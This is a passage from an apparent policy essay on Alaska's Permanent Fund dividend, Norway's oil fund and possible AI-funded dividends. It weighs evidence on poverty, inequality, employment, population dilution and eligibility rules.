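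Berman and Random Reamey estimated in "Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska" (2016) that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people statewide out of poverty each year. That is 2% to 3% of the population, a large effect for a payment that doesn't depend on income.

These estimates subtract the dividend from people's incomes and assume that they would have earned the same without it. They also use a national poverty line, although food and heating fuel cost far more in remote Alaskan villages. A family that the dividend lifts just above the line may still be unable to afford the basic needs the line is meant to cover.

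Today's dividend probably has a good deal smaller effect on poverty than Berman measured. Payments from 2011 to 2015 averaged about $1,380, and the $1,000 paid in 2025 was worth only a little over half as much after inflation.

Some evidence suggests that the dividend improves children's health. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer, in "Universal Cash Transfers Reduce Childhood Obesity Rates" (2019), found that an additional $1,000 in dividends reduced a child's chance of being obese at age three by up to 4.5 percentage points. The effect is surprisingly large for that sum, so it needs confirmation from other places. If it is right, measuring the dividend only by how many people it lifts over the poverty line leaves out part of its effect.

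### Income inequality in Alaska

An equal dividend should reduce income inequality a little. If average income is $44,000 per person and the Gini coefficient is 0.43, adding $1,000 to every income would lower the coefficient to about 0.42, and adding $3,000 would lower it to about 0.40. This arithmetic leaves out any change in what people earn or save.

Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, used Census data from 2010 to 2024 to compare Alaskan households' investment income. Interest, dividends, rents and royalties provided 9.5% of household income for the top tenth of households and 3.2% for everyone else. Counting the Permanent Fund dividend raised these figures to 10.5% and 7.1%, which narrowed the gap by 46%. Keithley estimates that the gap would have narrowed by about 73% if the state had followed the statutory dividend formula since 2016.

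Those numbers support the claim that the dividend gives ordinary households a form of capital income, which is the aim of universal basic capital. They don't measure income inequality. A $1,000 payment is always a larger percentage of a small income than of a large one, so part of the result follows from arithmetic.

By contrast, "Can an Oil-Rich Economy Reduce Its Income Inequality?" (2017), by Kyle Kozminski and Jungho Baek, analysed yearly data for Alaska and found that the dividend was associated with higher income inequality in both the short and the long run. One possible reason is that richer families can save the dividend and earn a return on it, while poorer families have to spend it.

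But this could explain only a slow increase, since the payment reduces relative differences in income on the day it arrives. With only one state and a few decades of data, it is also hard to separate the dividend's effects from those of oil booms, migration and national trends that changed Alaskan incomes at the same time. The dividend almost certainly reduces inequality immediately, but its long-run effect is unsettled.

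### Who loses most when the dividend is cut

A dividend cut costs every recipient the same amount, so it takes the largest share of income from the poorest. If the state cuts the dividend by $1,000, a family of four with an income of $40,000 loses $4,000, or 10% of its income, while a family of four with an income of $200,000 loses 2%.

If the state instead raised the same $8,000 from these two families with a flat income tax, the rate would be 3.3%. The poorer family would pay about $1,330 and the richer one $6,670. Federal tax makes the difference even larger, because adults generally owe it on their dividends and a high earner would have kept less of the dividend.

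In a 2016 report for the University of Alaska Anchorage, Gunnar Knapp, Matthew Berman and Guettabi compared ways to close the state's budget deficit. They found that cutting the dividend would hurt low-income families more than any other option they studied. The cut would also fall entirely on Alaskans, whereas an income tax would collect some money from people who work in the state but live elsewhere. Researchers at the same university estimated that a $1,000 cut would push another 12,000 to 15,000 people below the poverty line.

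Poor families could still lose more than they gain from a larger dividend if the state pays for it by closing a clinic or village school they depend on. The comparison with an income tax holds services constant, which is the fairest way to judge the dividend cut itself.

### Incomes and wealth in Norway

Norway's incomes are among the most equal in the world. Statistics Norway puts the Gini coefficient for household income after taxes and benefits at about 0.25 in recent years. About one person in ten lives on less than 60% of the median income, the usual European threshold for low income, and roughly a tenth of children live in households that have been below that line over several years.

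A relative poverty line rises with median income, so some people below it in Norway would be above the official poverty line in the United States. But even with one of the world's largest public funds and an extensive welfare state, some people in Norway still have incomes well below the median.

The official income figures also understate incomes at the top, because business owners can leave profits in their companies instead of paying themselves dividends, and household statistics don't count these retained profits. Rolf Aaberge, Jørgen Modalsli and Ola Vestad, researchers at Statistics Norway, found in 2020 that including them greatly increased the income share of the richest 1%.

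Wealth in Norway is far less equal than income. The richest tenth of households own about half of all private net wealth, and the richest 1% own more than a fifth. A government can guarantee high minimum incomes and still leave private ownership concentrated. Huang and Manning, following Rawls, object to welfare-state capitalism because it allows this.

The wealth figures leave out the oil fund because no household owns it. Suppose private wealth averaged NOK 2 million per person with a Gini coefficient of 0.7. Crediting each person with NOK 4 million from the fund would reduce the coefficient to about 0.23. But Norwegians can't sell that share, borrow against it or leave it to their children, so counting it would make the country's wealth look much more equal without giving anyone the security or influence of a private fortune.

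### How much credit the oil fund deserves

Norway already had unusually equal incomes when the oil fund received its first deposit in 1996. Denmark, Finland and Sweden also have low inequality by international standards, with Gini coefficients between about 0.26 and 0.30, and they built their welfare states mainly with taxes. In the OECD's 2026 survey of Norway, Blöchliger connects the country's high living standards and low inequality to broader economic and social strengths. These include a skilled workforce and a widely supported system of wage bargaining, which narrows pay differences before taxes.

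Norway's oil fund probably isn't the main reason Norwegian incomes are so equal, but it does make the welfare state cheaper for taxpayers. Spending from the fund equals 12.6% of the normal output of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and shipping, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget*. Without the fund, Norway would need much higher taxes or much less public spending. How poor people fared would then depend on which taxes the government raised and which services it cut.

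Income statistics may also miss part of what the fund pays for. Free surgery and subsidised nursery places save families money but don't usually count as household income.

Comparing Norway with Alaska can't settle whether services or dividends do more for the poor. Norway's fund is about three times larger per resident, and its government runs a complete national welfare system. In Alaska, the US federal government provides or helps finance pensions, food assistance and health coverage. The Alaskan studies come closer to isolating the effect of one payment, while the Norwegian figures reflect all of the country's policies that affect incomes.

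## Effects on work

A floor of 10 coins costs the village of ten 20 coins only if everyone keeps working. Under a strict top-up, the villager who earns 8 coins ends up with 10, the same as if they had earned nothing. If the four poorest all stop working, the floor costs 40 coins. The villager who earns 10 could then stop as well, raising the cost to 50. An equal share of 2 coins doesn't create this problem, because nobody loses it by working and few people could live on it.

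### How a payment can reduce work

People with more income can afford more free time. Economists call the resulting change in work the income effect. If the payment shrinks as earnings rise, each hour of work brings in less. This gives people another reason to work less, called the substitution effect.

Suppose a woman can earn $20 an hour and choose how many hours she works. She might receive $1,000 a month unconditionally, or a monthly benefit of $1,000 that falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns.

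| Hours a month | Earnings | Total with unconditional $1,000 | Total with withdrawn benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 150 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |

Going from 50 hours to 100 raises her income by $1,000 with the unconditional payment, but by only $500, or $10 an hour, with the benefit that falls as she earns more. If she also receives a second benefit that falls by 30 cents per dollar earned, she keeps $4 an hour.

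The withdrawn benefit pays her nothing at 150 hours, but it could still affect her choice. Cutting back to 50 hours would cost her $1,500 a month, instead of the $2,000 it would cost without the benefit.

A universal payment financed by a tax on earnings weakens the reward for work as much as a guaranteed floor that is withdrawn at the same rate as earnings rise, since both leave people with the same net income. Alaska's dividend avoids this because the money comes from a fund, and a dividend from AI shares would avoid it too.

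Cash can also help people work, for instance by paying for childcare or a car repair. Theory therefore can't settle whether a payment reduces work, or by how much.

### Employment in Alaska

Nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with similar neighbours who get nothing. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska" built from other states. They used data on people aged 16 and over from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, for 1977 to 2015. They weighted the states so that their average resembled Alaska before the first dividend in 1982, in employment and in the age, education and industries of its people. For the employment comparison, the synthetic Alaska combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

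Alaska's employment rate did not drop below the synthetic one after 1982, as would be expected if the dividend discouraged people from having jobs. From 1982 to 2014 it was on average 0.1 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. Jones and Marinescu then repeated the comparison for other states and starting years, where no dividend began, and 94% of these 1,836 comparisons produced a larger gap than Alaska's.

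The share of Alaskans working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points relative to synthetic Alaska (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.2), or 17% of its earlier level. Married women accounted for much of the change. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs, though others may have entered part-time work from outside the labour force.

Jones and Marinescu's part-time result depended more on their method than their employment result did. Using the same mix of states for both outcomes, they found that employment rose by 3.2 points, while the part-time increase shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The part-time increase nearly disappeared when they compared Alaska with Washington alone.

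Alaska was also going through other large changes. Companies finished the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1977, and the state abolished its income tax in 1980. The tax repeal might have encouraged work and hidden a negative effect of the dividend. Jones and Marinescu found no change in employment or part-time work after the repeal, but they had very little data between the repeal and the first dividend.

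### Spending the dividend creates jobs

Earlier research on Swedish lottery winners suggests that Alaska's dividend should have reduced employment. Winning about $140,000 reduced the chance of having a job by 2 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu calculate that a lifetime of dividends is worth about $119,000 to an average Alaskan household, so a proportional response would lower employment by 1.7 percentage points.

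Their explanation is that Alaskans spend the money, so local businesses need more workers. The average dividend was $1,495 per person in 2010 dollars. If people spend half of that, and 69% of the spending stays in Alaska, local businesses take in another $516 per person. Studies of government spending suggest that each $100,000 spent creates about 1.9 jobs, so the dividend would raise employment by 1.0 percentage point. This would offset part of the 1.7-point loss, leaving a fall of 0.7 points.

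The confidence interval includes both a fall of 0.7 points and the full fall of 1.7 points. The employment data are therefore consistent with the explanation, but they don't show that extra spending created any jobs.

Jones and Marinescu looked for more direct evidence by comparing industries. A restaurant in Anchorage gains customers when Alaskans have more money, but a factory that sells to the rest of the country doesn't. If local spending offsets the income effect, employment should fall less in industries that sell locally, which economists call non-tradable. They found that employment fell by 4.8 points in tradable industries and hardly changed in non-tradable ones. Part-time work followed a similar pattern, but neither change was statistically significant.

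They expected this pattern but call the evidence only suggestive, and it may be weaker than that. In these comparisons, synthetic Alaska matched the real Alaska very poorly before 1982. For employment in both groups of industries, more than 99% of their placebo comparisons had a better match.

### What happens when the cheque is larger

*Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2023) found a small fall in work. It compared the change in work after October, when the state normally pays the dividend, between years with large dividends and years with small ones. The size of the dividend depends little on Alaska's economy because the fund invests worldwide. The data came from the Current Population Survey for 1994 to 2017 and covered household heads and their spouses aged 20 to 55.

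An extra $1,000 per person from Alaska's dividend reduced employed women's work by about 1.3 hours a week, and the effect lasted until February. Women with a child of five or younger cut back by more than 2 hours. The share of women with jobs didn't change significantly. The share of men with jobs was 1.7 percentage points higher until December, and the increase was mostly among men without children at home. Bibler and colleagues think these men found work because Alaskans were spending their dividends.

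Men and women together worked 0.57 fewer hours a week per person, or 1.9% of the average. The drop lasted about five months, so it comes to 0.8% over a year. The same calculation for every other state, where nobody receives a dividend, produced no fall in women's hours or rise in men's employment as large as Alaska's.

This can be reconciled with Jones and Marinescu's result. Someone who goes from 40 hours a week to 30 still counts as employed, so total hours can fall while employment stays the same. A 0.8% fall in total work is also equivalent to only about half a percentage point of employment, which is far too small for a comparison with synthetic Alaska to detect reliably.

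The part-time result suggests a loss of hours similar to the one Bibler and colleagues found. If the 1.8% of Alaskans in the additional part-time jobs had all moved from 40 hours a week to 20, total hours would have fallen by about 1.5%. The estimate by Bibler and colleagues implies a fall of 1.2% for a dividend of around $1,500.

But the two methods measure different responses. A mother who works part-time all year because she can count on a dividend every autumn does so both before and after October, so Bibler and colleagues can't detect her decision, while the comparison with synthetic Alaska can include it. However, an average over 33 years is a poor way to detect a few months of shorter hours each winter.

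A third Alaskan study, by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn in 2018, found larger reductions in work. A 10% rise in income from the dividend was associated with about 1% less work for both men and women. Their estimate relies largely on bigger families receiving more money, and Bibler and colleagues object that family size also affects work in other ways. Comparing Alaskans with one another also leaves out any jobs that dividend spending creates for everybody.

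Together, the studies make it very unlikely that the dividend caused a large fall in employment. But they suggest a modest reduction in hours worked, especially among mothers of young children, who may value the time at home more than the lost pay.

### The negative income tax experiments

The US government tested larger payments in four randomised experiments between 1968 and 1980, with about 8,700 participants. Families received a guaranteed income that shrank as they earned more, so both the income and substitution effects could reduce work. In a 1985 review, the economist Philip Robins found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three.

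The Seattle and Denver experiment offered the most generous payments. Employment there fell by 3.3 percentage points and earnings by 7.4%, according to a study by David Price and Jae Song that Bibler and colleagues cite. Price and Song followed participants for four decades and found that they earned about $1,800 less a year after the payments ended, mainly because they earned less in their fifties.

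These estimates probably overstate the fall in work. Families received larger payments if they reported lower earnings, so they had a reason to hide some of what they earned. Many participants also dropped out. Riddell and Riddell (2024) reanalysed the results for single mothers and found that the random assignment had failed in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle.

Riddell and Riddell found that single mothers who had already been on welfare worked more in the Denver experiment and in a similar Canadian one in Manitoba. This fits the incentives, since a benefit that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned discourages work compared with no benefit, but encourages it compared with welfare that falls by 80 cents. In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep it if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group,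 a small effect in the same direction, although a change in the rules for other unemployed people makes the result hard to interpret.

A floor could therefore increase work among people whose present benefits shrink quickly, and reduce it among people who had no benefits to lose.

### A thousand dollars a month

The best recent American evidence comes from a trial by OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 who received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Illinois or Texas, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900. The payments didn't shrink as people earned more, so the trial mainly measured the income effect.

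According to the January 2026 revision of the results, the payments reduced the share of participants who were in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points. Participants worked one to two hours a week less and earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group. Partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar the programme paid, household income from other sources fell by 28 cents, so a household that received $11,400 a year more than the comparison payment earned about $3,200 less.

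Advocates of basic income often hope that people will use the money to hold out for a better job. In this trial the average spell without work grew from 7.8 months to 8.6, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents. Participants spent most of the freed time on leisure. They felt better during the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

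CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* gives a more favourable account of the results, stressing education and describing a participant who used the money to build a graphic design business. This account may be partly right for younger participants, for whom the estimated effects on education were larger, but across the whole trial Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on degrees or on starting a business.

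The trial's results are unusually reliable. About 96% of participants answered the final survey, and the researchers could check many of the answers against employers' records. If anything, those records showed a larger fall in work than the survey did.

### Smaller trials

Most other American pilots have been too small to detect an effect of this size. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 30 were randomised and published results on employment. Payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points in those 30, but the results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.0. In the four pilots that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

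The smaller pilots' results vary so widely largely because of chance. Half of the 30 pilots paid 151 people or fewer. A pilot that compares 151 recipients with 175 other people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, assuming about half the people have jobs. On the same assumption, the OpenResearch trial's margin is less than 4 points. The pilots also lost track of 37% of their participants on average, and people who have found a job or moved away may be less likely to answer a survey.

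These are the main results from the larger American pilots and two newer trials:

| Programme | Payment | Paid / comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas | $1,000 a month, 3 years | 1,000 / 2,000 | Participation down 4.1 points, 1–2 fewer hours a week |
| Compton Pledge, California | About $450 a month, 2 years | 695 / 1,402 households | Moderate fall in other income |
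| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | $400 a month, 9 months | 1,067 / 730 | No significant effect on work |
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | $333 a month, about 6 years | 400 / 600, paid $20 | No effect found on mothers' employment |
| Alameda, California | $1,000 a month, 2 years | 150 / 180 | No detectable fall in hours, more part-time work |
| Basic income pilot, Germany | €1,200 a month, 3 years | 122 / 1,580 | About 40 hours a week in both groups |

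In the City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026), recipients moved from full-time to part-time jobs, as in Alaska. But a quarter of them were 62 or older and fewer than half were working when they applied, so many had little work to give up. The German trial, which reported in 2025, covered single people aged 21 to 40 with middling incomes. Its results are evidence against the idea that people quit work as soon as they can, but with 122 recipients it could easily have missed a drop of one hour of work a week.

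The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for guaranteed income, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. It draws on participants' own accounts as well as randomised trials, and emphasises that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. Many pilots began during the recovery from the pandemic, when employment was also rising among people who received no payments. Corinth and Mayhew work for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, but they are right to give the large trials more weight.

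In poor countries the effect seems to go the other way. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a review of 115 studies of 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found that on average people worked more after receiving cash. A farmer who can finally buy a cow or a sewing machine has more profitable work to do, while an American with a steady job usually already has the tools for it. A global floor like the one the Windfall Trust has proposed would therefore be less likely to discourage work than a national one in a rich country.

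### Has oil money made Norwegians work less?

Norway's oil fund doesn't send cheques to individuals, so the argument there is about how the money affects the country as a whole. Martin Bech Holte, an economist who used to run McKinsey's Norwegian office, argues in "Landet som ble for rikt" ("The Country That Became Too Rich", 2025) that easy oil money has weakened both work and productivity. He says politicians who can always draw on the fund don't have to choose between good projects and bad ones, or reform benefits that keep people out of work.

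Some facts support his argument. Norway has one of the highest rates of sick leave in the world. Employees normally receive full pay from their first day of illness for up to a year, and about a tenth of working-age adults receive disability benefits. Productivity in the mainland economy has also grown much more slowly since the mid-2000s than in the decade before.

Economists who disagree point out that productivity growth slowed at about the same time in most rich countries, including many without oil. Norwegians work short hours, roughly 1,400 a year per worker, but so do Danes and Germans. The share of Norwegians with a job is well above the average for rich countries. Norway introduced full sick pay in 1978, eighteen years before the first deposit into the fund, though oil was already making the country richer.

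Hilde Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud found in "Boom or Gloom?" (2016) that growth in the Norwegian oil industry raised productivity in other industries, perhaps because suppliers learned from difficult offshore projects. This is evidence against the claim that oil is bad for productivity in general. But Holte's complaint is about how the government spends the oil money, and it could waste that money even if drilling made other industries more productive.

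Spending from Norway's oil fund can also encourage work. It covers more than a quarter of the government's budget, and raising the same sum through income tax would leave workers with less of each extra krone they earned. But oil has also made Norwegians richer, so they can work less.

These effects seem very hard to separate, because we can't observe Norway without its fund. Full sick pay probably increases absence, but that results from the benefit's rules, and a government could pay for the same benefit out of taxes. Holte's more original point is that a large fund removes the pressure to change those rules. The evidence so far doesn't show that he is right. If he is, equal cash shares have an advantage over public services, because a household that wastes its dividend bears the cost itself.

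### From a dividend to a living

Alaska's results can't simply be scaled up to larger payments. A payment large enough to live on would give everyone the choice to leave their job, which almost nobody can do with a $1,000 dividend. Scaling up the fall of 0.8% per $1,000 gives a fall in work of nearly 10% at $12,000 a year and 40% at $50,000, though the 40% figure is little more than a guess.

Studies of lottery winners are a better guide to the effects of large payments. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study in which American winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, compared with 16 cents less for individual participants in the OpenResearch trial. At those rates, $12,000 a year would lower a person's earnings by about $1,900 to $6,200. That is 4% to 13% of average American wages, which are very roughly $49,000 per adult, including adults without jobs. Jones and Marinescu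 note that the income effect in the Swedish lottery study was proportional to the prize, which gives some support to multiplying a per-dollar rate by the size of the payment.

Temporary trials can still underestimate or overestimate how much a permanent scheme would reduce work. Participants in a three-year trial know that they will need a job when it ends, so they may hesitate to leave one. More people might stop work if the payment were permanent, or if they saw friends and neighbours stop too. But some people might treat a temporary payment as a rare chance to take time off, which would make the response larger in a trial than in a permanent scheme.

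A trial that pays one person in a thousand also can't show what happens when everyone receives money. More spending could create jobs, as Jones and Marinescu believe it did in Alaska. In a whole country already close to full employment, the extra spending might mostly raise prices, and the central bank might then raise interest rates. Korinek and Juelfs add that if people became less willing to work, employers would have to offer higher wages or better conditions, which would keep some people in their jobs.

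How a payment is financed matters at least as much for work as the payment itself. A $1,000 dividend from an AI fund needs no tax on wages. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.1 trillion annually and probably require such a tax, which would also discourage work.

A floor costs noticeably more if people respond by working even moderately less. Bringing every American up to the poverty line costs about $190 billion if nobody changes how much they work. If households instead earn 28 cents less for every dollar they receive, as in the OpenResearch trial, the government must also make up the lost earnings. Those extra payments reduce earnings again, so the total comes to 190 ÷ (1 − 0.28), or about $264 billion. A $350 billion payout would then leave about $250 per person for equal shares instead of $470. A strict top-up would cost still more, because people below the line would gain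 nothing by earning more.

### If machines do the work

When AI lowers the value of a person's work, others lose less if he works less. Suppose a man earns $20 an hour, pays $5 of it in tax and decides that an hour with his children is worth more to him than the $15 he would take home. He is better off working an hour less, and everyone else loses the $5 in tax. If AI pushes his wage down to $4 and he pays tax at the same rate, they lose only $1.

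Korinek and Juelfs apply this idea to a whole economy, asking how a planner who wanted to maximise total welfare would divide up work as machines produced more and labour became less valuable. The planner would gradually let people stop working, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Most welfare systems instead press these people to find work. Once machines produced enough, nobody would need to work, though people who liked their jobs could keep them.

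A job can provide structure, purpose and friends as well as a wage. Korinek and Juelfs accept that society might have good reason to encourage work if people underestimate these other benefits or if work helps keep politics stable. They expect that there would eventually be better ways to provide such things than keeping people in jobs with no other use. The OpenResearch results give a slight reason for caution, since having both more leisure and more money didn't make participants happier for longer than a year. But those participants lived in a society where most people their age had jobs, and it might be easier to enjoy free time when everybody has it.

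A fall in work would still do harm today, while AI remains a tool. Human labour produces most income, taxes on labour pay for most public services, and a scheme that led millions of people to stop working would shrink the economy that funds it. Under full automation, machines would generate the money, so shorter working hours would hardly reduce it. A government that must choose a scheme before it knows how far automation will go could start with a modest unconditional dividend and a floor that it withdraws slowly. It could then raise the dividend as wages fall, when discouraging work would do less harm and more people would need the money.

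## Population growth and who counts as a member

If an eleventh person joins the village of ten, each equal share of its 20 coins falls from 2 coins to 1.82. A floor of 10 coins costs nothing extra if the newcomer earns 30 coins, but 10 coins more if the newcomer earns nothing. New members reduce equal shares unless the fund grows too, whereas their effect on the cost of a floor depends on how poor they are.

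### The dilution rule

Suppose a fund is worth F, pays out a fraction p of its value each year and has N members, so that each receives pF/N. Over the year it earns a return r after inflation and receives new deposits worth a fraction c of its value. It ends the year at F(1 + r + c − p). If membership grows at a rate n, the next payment equals the last one multiplied by

(1 + r + c − p) / (1 + n).

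When these rates are small, the payment grows by about r + c − p − n a year.

If a fund earns 4% a year, pays out 5% and receives no deposits, and the population grows by 0.5% a year, each person's payment falls by about 1.5% a year. Over twenty years, a $1,000 payment falls by 26%, to $740. Most of this drop occurs because the fund pays out more than it earns, which would reduce the payment by 18% even with a constant population. If the fund paid out only what it earned, population growth would reduce the payment by about 9.5%.

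To keep the payment constant, the fund would have to pay out 3.5% instead of 5%, so the first payment would be $700. For about 24 years, members would get less than under the 5% rule, and they would get more every year after that.

### What growth does to a floor

If the poverty rate and the average shortfall don't change, the cost of a floor grows as fast as the population.

The $7 trillion fund in Sanders's bill would pay out $350 billion in its first year, and bringing every American up to the poverty line would cost an estimated $190 billion. On the assumptions above, after twenty years the payout would fall to about $286 billion and the cost of the floor would rise to $210 billion. People at the floor would still receive their full guaranteed income, but the money left for equal shares would shrink from about $470 per person to $204. After about 41 years, the fund could no longer cover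 the full cost of the floor.

Newcomers who work also pay taxes, which can help finance a floor. They add nothing to a fund financed by investment returns unless the government puts some of those taxes into it.

### Alaska's recipients

Alaska's population grew by 60% between 1982 and 2024, but the number of people receiving the dividend grew by only a third, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The table also shows what the dividend would have been if the state had divided the same total among only as many people as in 1982. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

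| Year | Residents | Recipients | Dividend | Dividend with 1982's number of recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 464,300 | 470,897 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2000 | 627,533 | 583,633 | $1,964 | $2,434 |
| 2005 | 663,253 | 597,639 | $846 | $1,073 |
| 2015 | 737,625 | 641,561 | $2,072 | $2,823 |
| 2016 | 739,828 | 638,178 | $1,022 | $1,385 |
| 2024 | 741,147 | 624,489 | $1,702 | $2,257 |

(In 1982 the state paid slightly more people than its official population estimate.)

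Over 42 years, growth in the number of recipients reduced each person's payment by about a quarter. All of this reduction had occurred by 2011, when the number of recipients peaked at 644,959.

Other causes have cut the dividend much more, and much faster, than population growth has. The dividend fell by 57% between 2000 and 2005, mainly because of poor investment returns, while the number of recipients rose by only 2.4%. It halved in 2016, when the state stopped following its formula, although there were slightly fewer recipients than the year before. *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025) reports that the old formula would have paid about $3,800 in 2025 instead of $1,000.

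The draw from the fund rose by 40% between fiscal years 2019 and 2026, from $2.7 billion to $3.8 billion, while the dividend fell from $1,600 to $1,000. Political decisions have had the largest effect on the size of the dividend since 2016, and neither returns nor population growth can explain this fall.

### Fund value per head

The value of each fund per resident removes the effect of annual budget decisions about how to divide the payout. These are rough figures after inflation, in 2025 dollars for Alaska and 2026 kroner for Norway:

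| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $79,000 | NOK 160,000 |
| 2010 | $69,000 | NOK 950,000 |
| 2020 | $111,000 | NOK 2.5 million |
| Latest | $114,000 (2025) | NOK 4 million (2026) |

Between 2000 and 2010, Alaska's fund hardly grew after inflation, partly because of two stock market crashes. The state's population grew by 13%, so the fund's value per resident fell by about 12%, the clearest case of dilution in either fund's history. Over the next ten years, the population grew by less than 3%, and strong returns raised the value per resident by about 60%.

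A fall in the markets can quickly erase such gains. In the year to June 2022, the fund shrank from $81.5 billion to $75.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's year-end values, while prices rose by 9%. The real value per resident fell by about 15% that year, more than it had fallen in the decade after 2000.

Dilution is currently a small problem for Alaska. If its fund earns its target of 5% after inflation, receives deposits worth 0.6% of its value and pays out 4.3%, the draw per resident should grow by about 1.1% a year, given recent population growth of 0.2%. If the fund earns only 4%, the draw per resident stays almost constant.

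Norway's population has grown by about a quarter since 2000, faster than Alaska's. If it had not grown, the oil fund would now be worth about NOK 5 million per resident instead of 4 million. But deposits of oil revenue and investment returns made the fund roughly thirty times larger after inflation, so most Norwegians would have had no reason to notice the dilution.

Norwegians may notice the effect of population growth once the oil money runs out. Norway's fiscal rule aims to keep the fund's total purchasing power constant, not its purchasing power per person. If the fund earns 3%, spends 3% and receives no deposits, and the population keeps growing by 0.9% a year, the fund's spending per head falls by 36% in fifty years. Taxpayers would have to make up the difference to keep pensions and services at their present level. Norway's population is also ageing, so the number of people entitled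 to pensions and care will grow faster than the total population.

### Dividends for years of residence

Alaska first tried to protect its established residents from dilution. A 1980 law gave each adult one dividend unit for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. A unit was worth $50 at first, so a resident of one year would get $50 and someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050.

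The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the scheme was unconstitutional. The majority held that it violated equal protection because it sorted genuine residents into permanent classes based on when they had arrived.

The state had justified the scheme as a way to encourage people to stay, promote careful management of the fund and reward residents for past contributions. The Court replied that paying people for the 21 years before the law existed couldn't serve the first two aims, and that the third was not a legitimate purpose. If a state could pay larger dividends to longer-term residents, it might also charge newcomers higher university fees or higher taxes. The opinion also quotes a state legislator who pointed out that Alaska couldn't have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

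Alaska's second justification was that as the population grows, "each individual share in the income stream is diluted". Residents who expected to share the fund with many more people later would want it to make riskier investments for quick returns. This argument has some merit, because if the population doubles, a dollar the fund saves now will eventually benefit today's residents only half as much as it otherwise would.

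Alaska's 1980 plan made newcomers bear the dilution from population growth. A lower payout rate would protect the payment per person without ranking residents by when they arrived. The Court left open whether Alaska could reward only the years of residence after the law took effect. The state instead paid equal dividends to all residents, including children.

A scheme may require new residents to wait before they qualify. New arrivals in Alaska can't claim the Permanent Fund dividend until they have lived in the state for a calendar year, according to the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Alaska Migration Data*. *Alaska Economic Trends* (2022) notes that some people move away before they file, and that military personnel apply less often because they would have to claim Alaskan residency.

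In 2024 only 84% of residents received the dividend. If everyone had been eligible and applied, the same money would have paid $1,434 each instead of $1,702. Eligibility rules and people's decisions not to apply therefore raised the payment by 19%.

### Does the dividend lead to more births?

A payment for every child could increase the number of members. Yonzan and colleagues found that Alaska's fertility rate rose by about 13% in the years after the first dividend, compared with a synthetic Alaska. In *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, Cowan and Douds also found more births in the two years after larger payments, particularly among people with low incomes.

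Some of these women may have had children earlier without having more of them. Luo and Zhou (2026), in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, tried to separate changes in timing from changes in family size, using survey data for 1976 to 2025. They compared the change in Alaska's birth rate with the change in other states for women of each age and generation, then divided the result into a timing effect, which depends on a woman's age, and a family-size effect, which depends on when she was born.

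Most of the early rise in births came from women having children sooner. Women in their early twenties became more likely to give birth, and women in their thirties less likely. Women born in the late 1960s had about 0.1 more children on average. For women starting families now, the projected effect is close to zero.

The estimates are less certain than their margins of error imply. Luo and Zhou had only six years of data from before the dividend, when pipeline work was drawing many people to Alaska. They also calculated the margins by treating each woman as a separate case, although only one state received the dividend. Anything else that happened to Alaskan families after 1982 could affect the result.

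Even the largest effect would dilute each share only slightly. An extra 0.1 children per woman, on top of about two, makes the next generation 5% larger, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points to yearly population growth. Larger payments might have larger effects. Singh and colleagues (2023) found more conceptions and births among families in North Carolina who received casino payments, which were several times the size of Alaska's dividend.

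### Do people move to collect it?

Evidence that the dividend attracts people to Alaska comes mostly from what people say they would do. In *Cash Transfers and Migration*, James and Watson (2024) ran an online survey experiment that asked people how willing they were to move for a cash payment and told them about Alaska's dividend. They combined the answers with earlier estimates of how taxes affect migration and concluded that similar state schemes would probably attract new residents.

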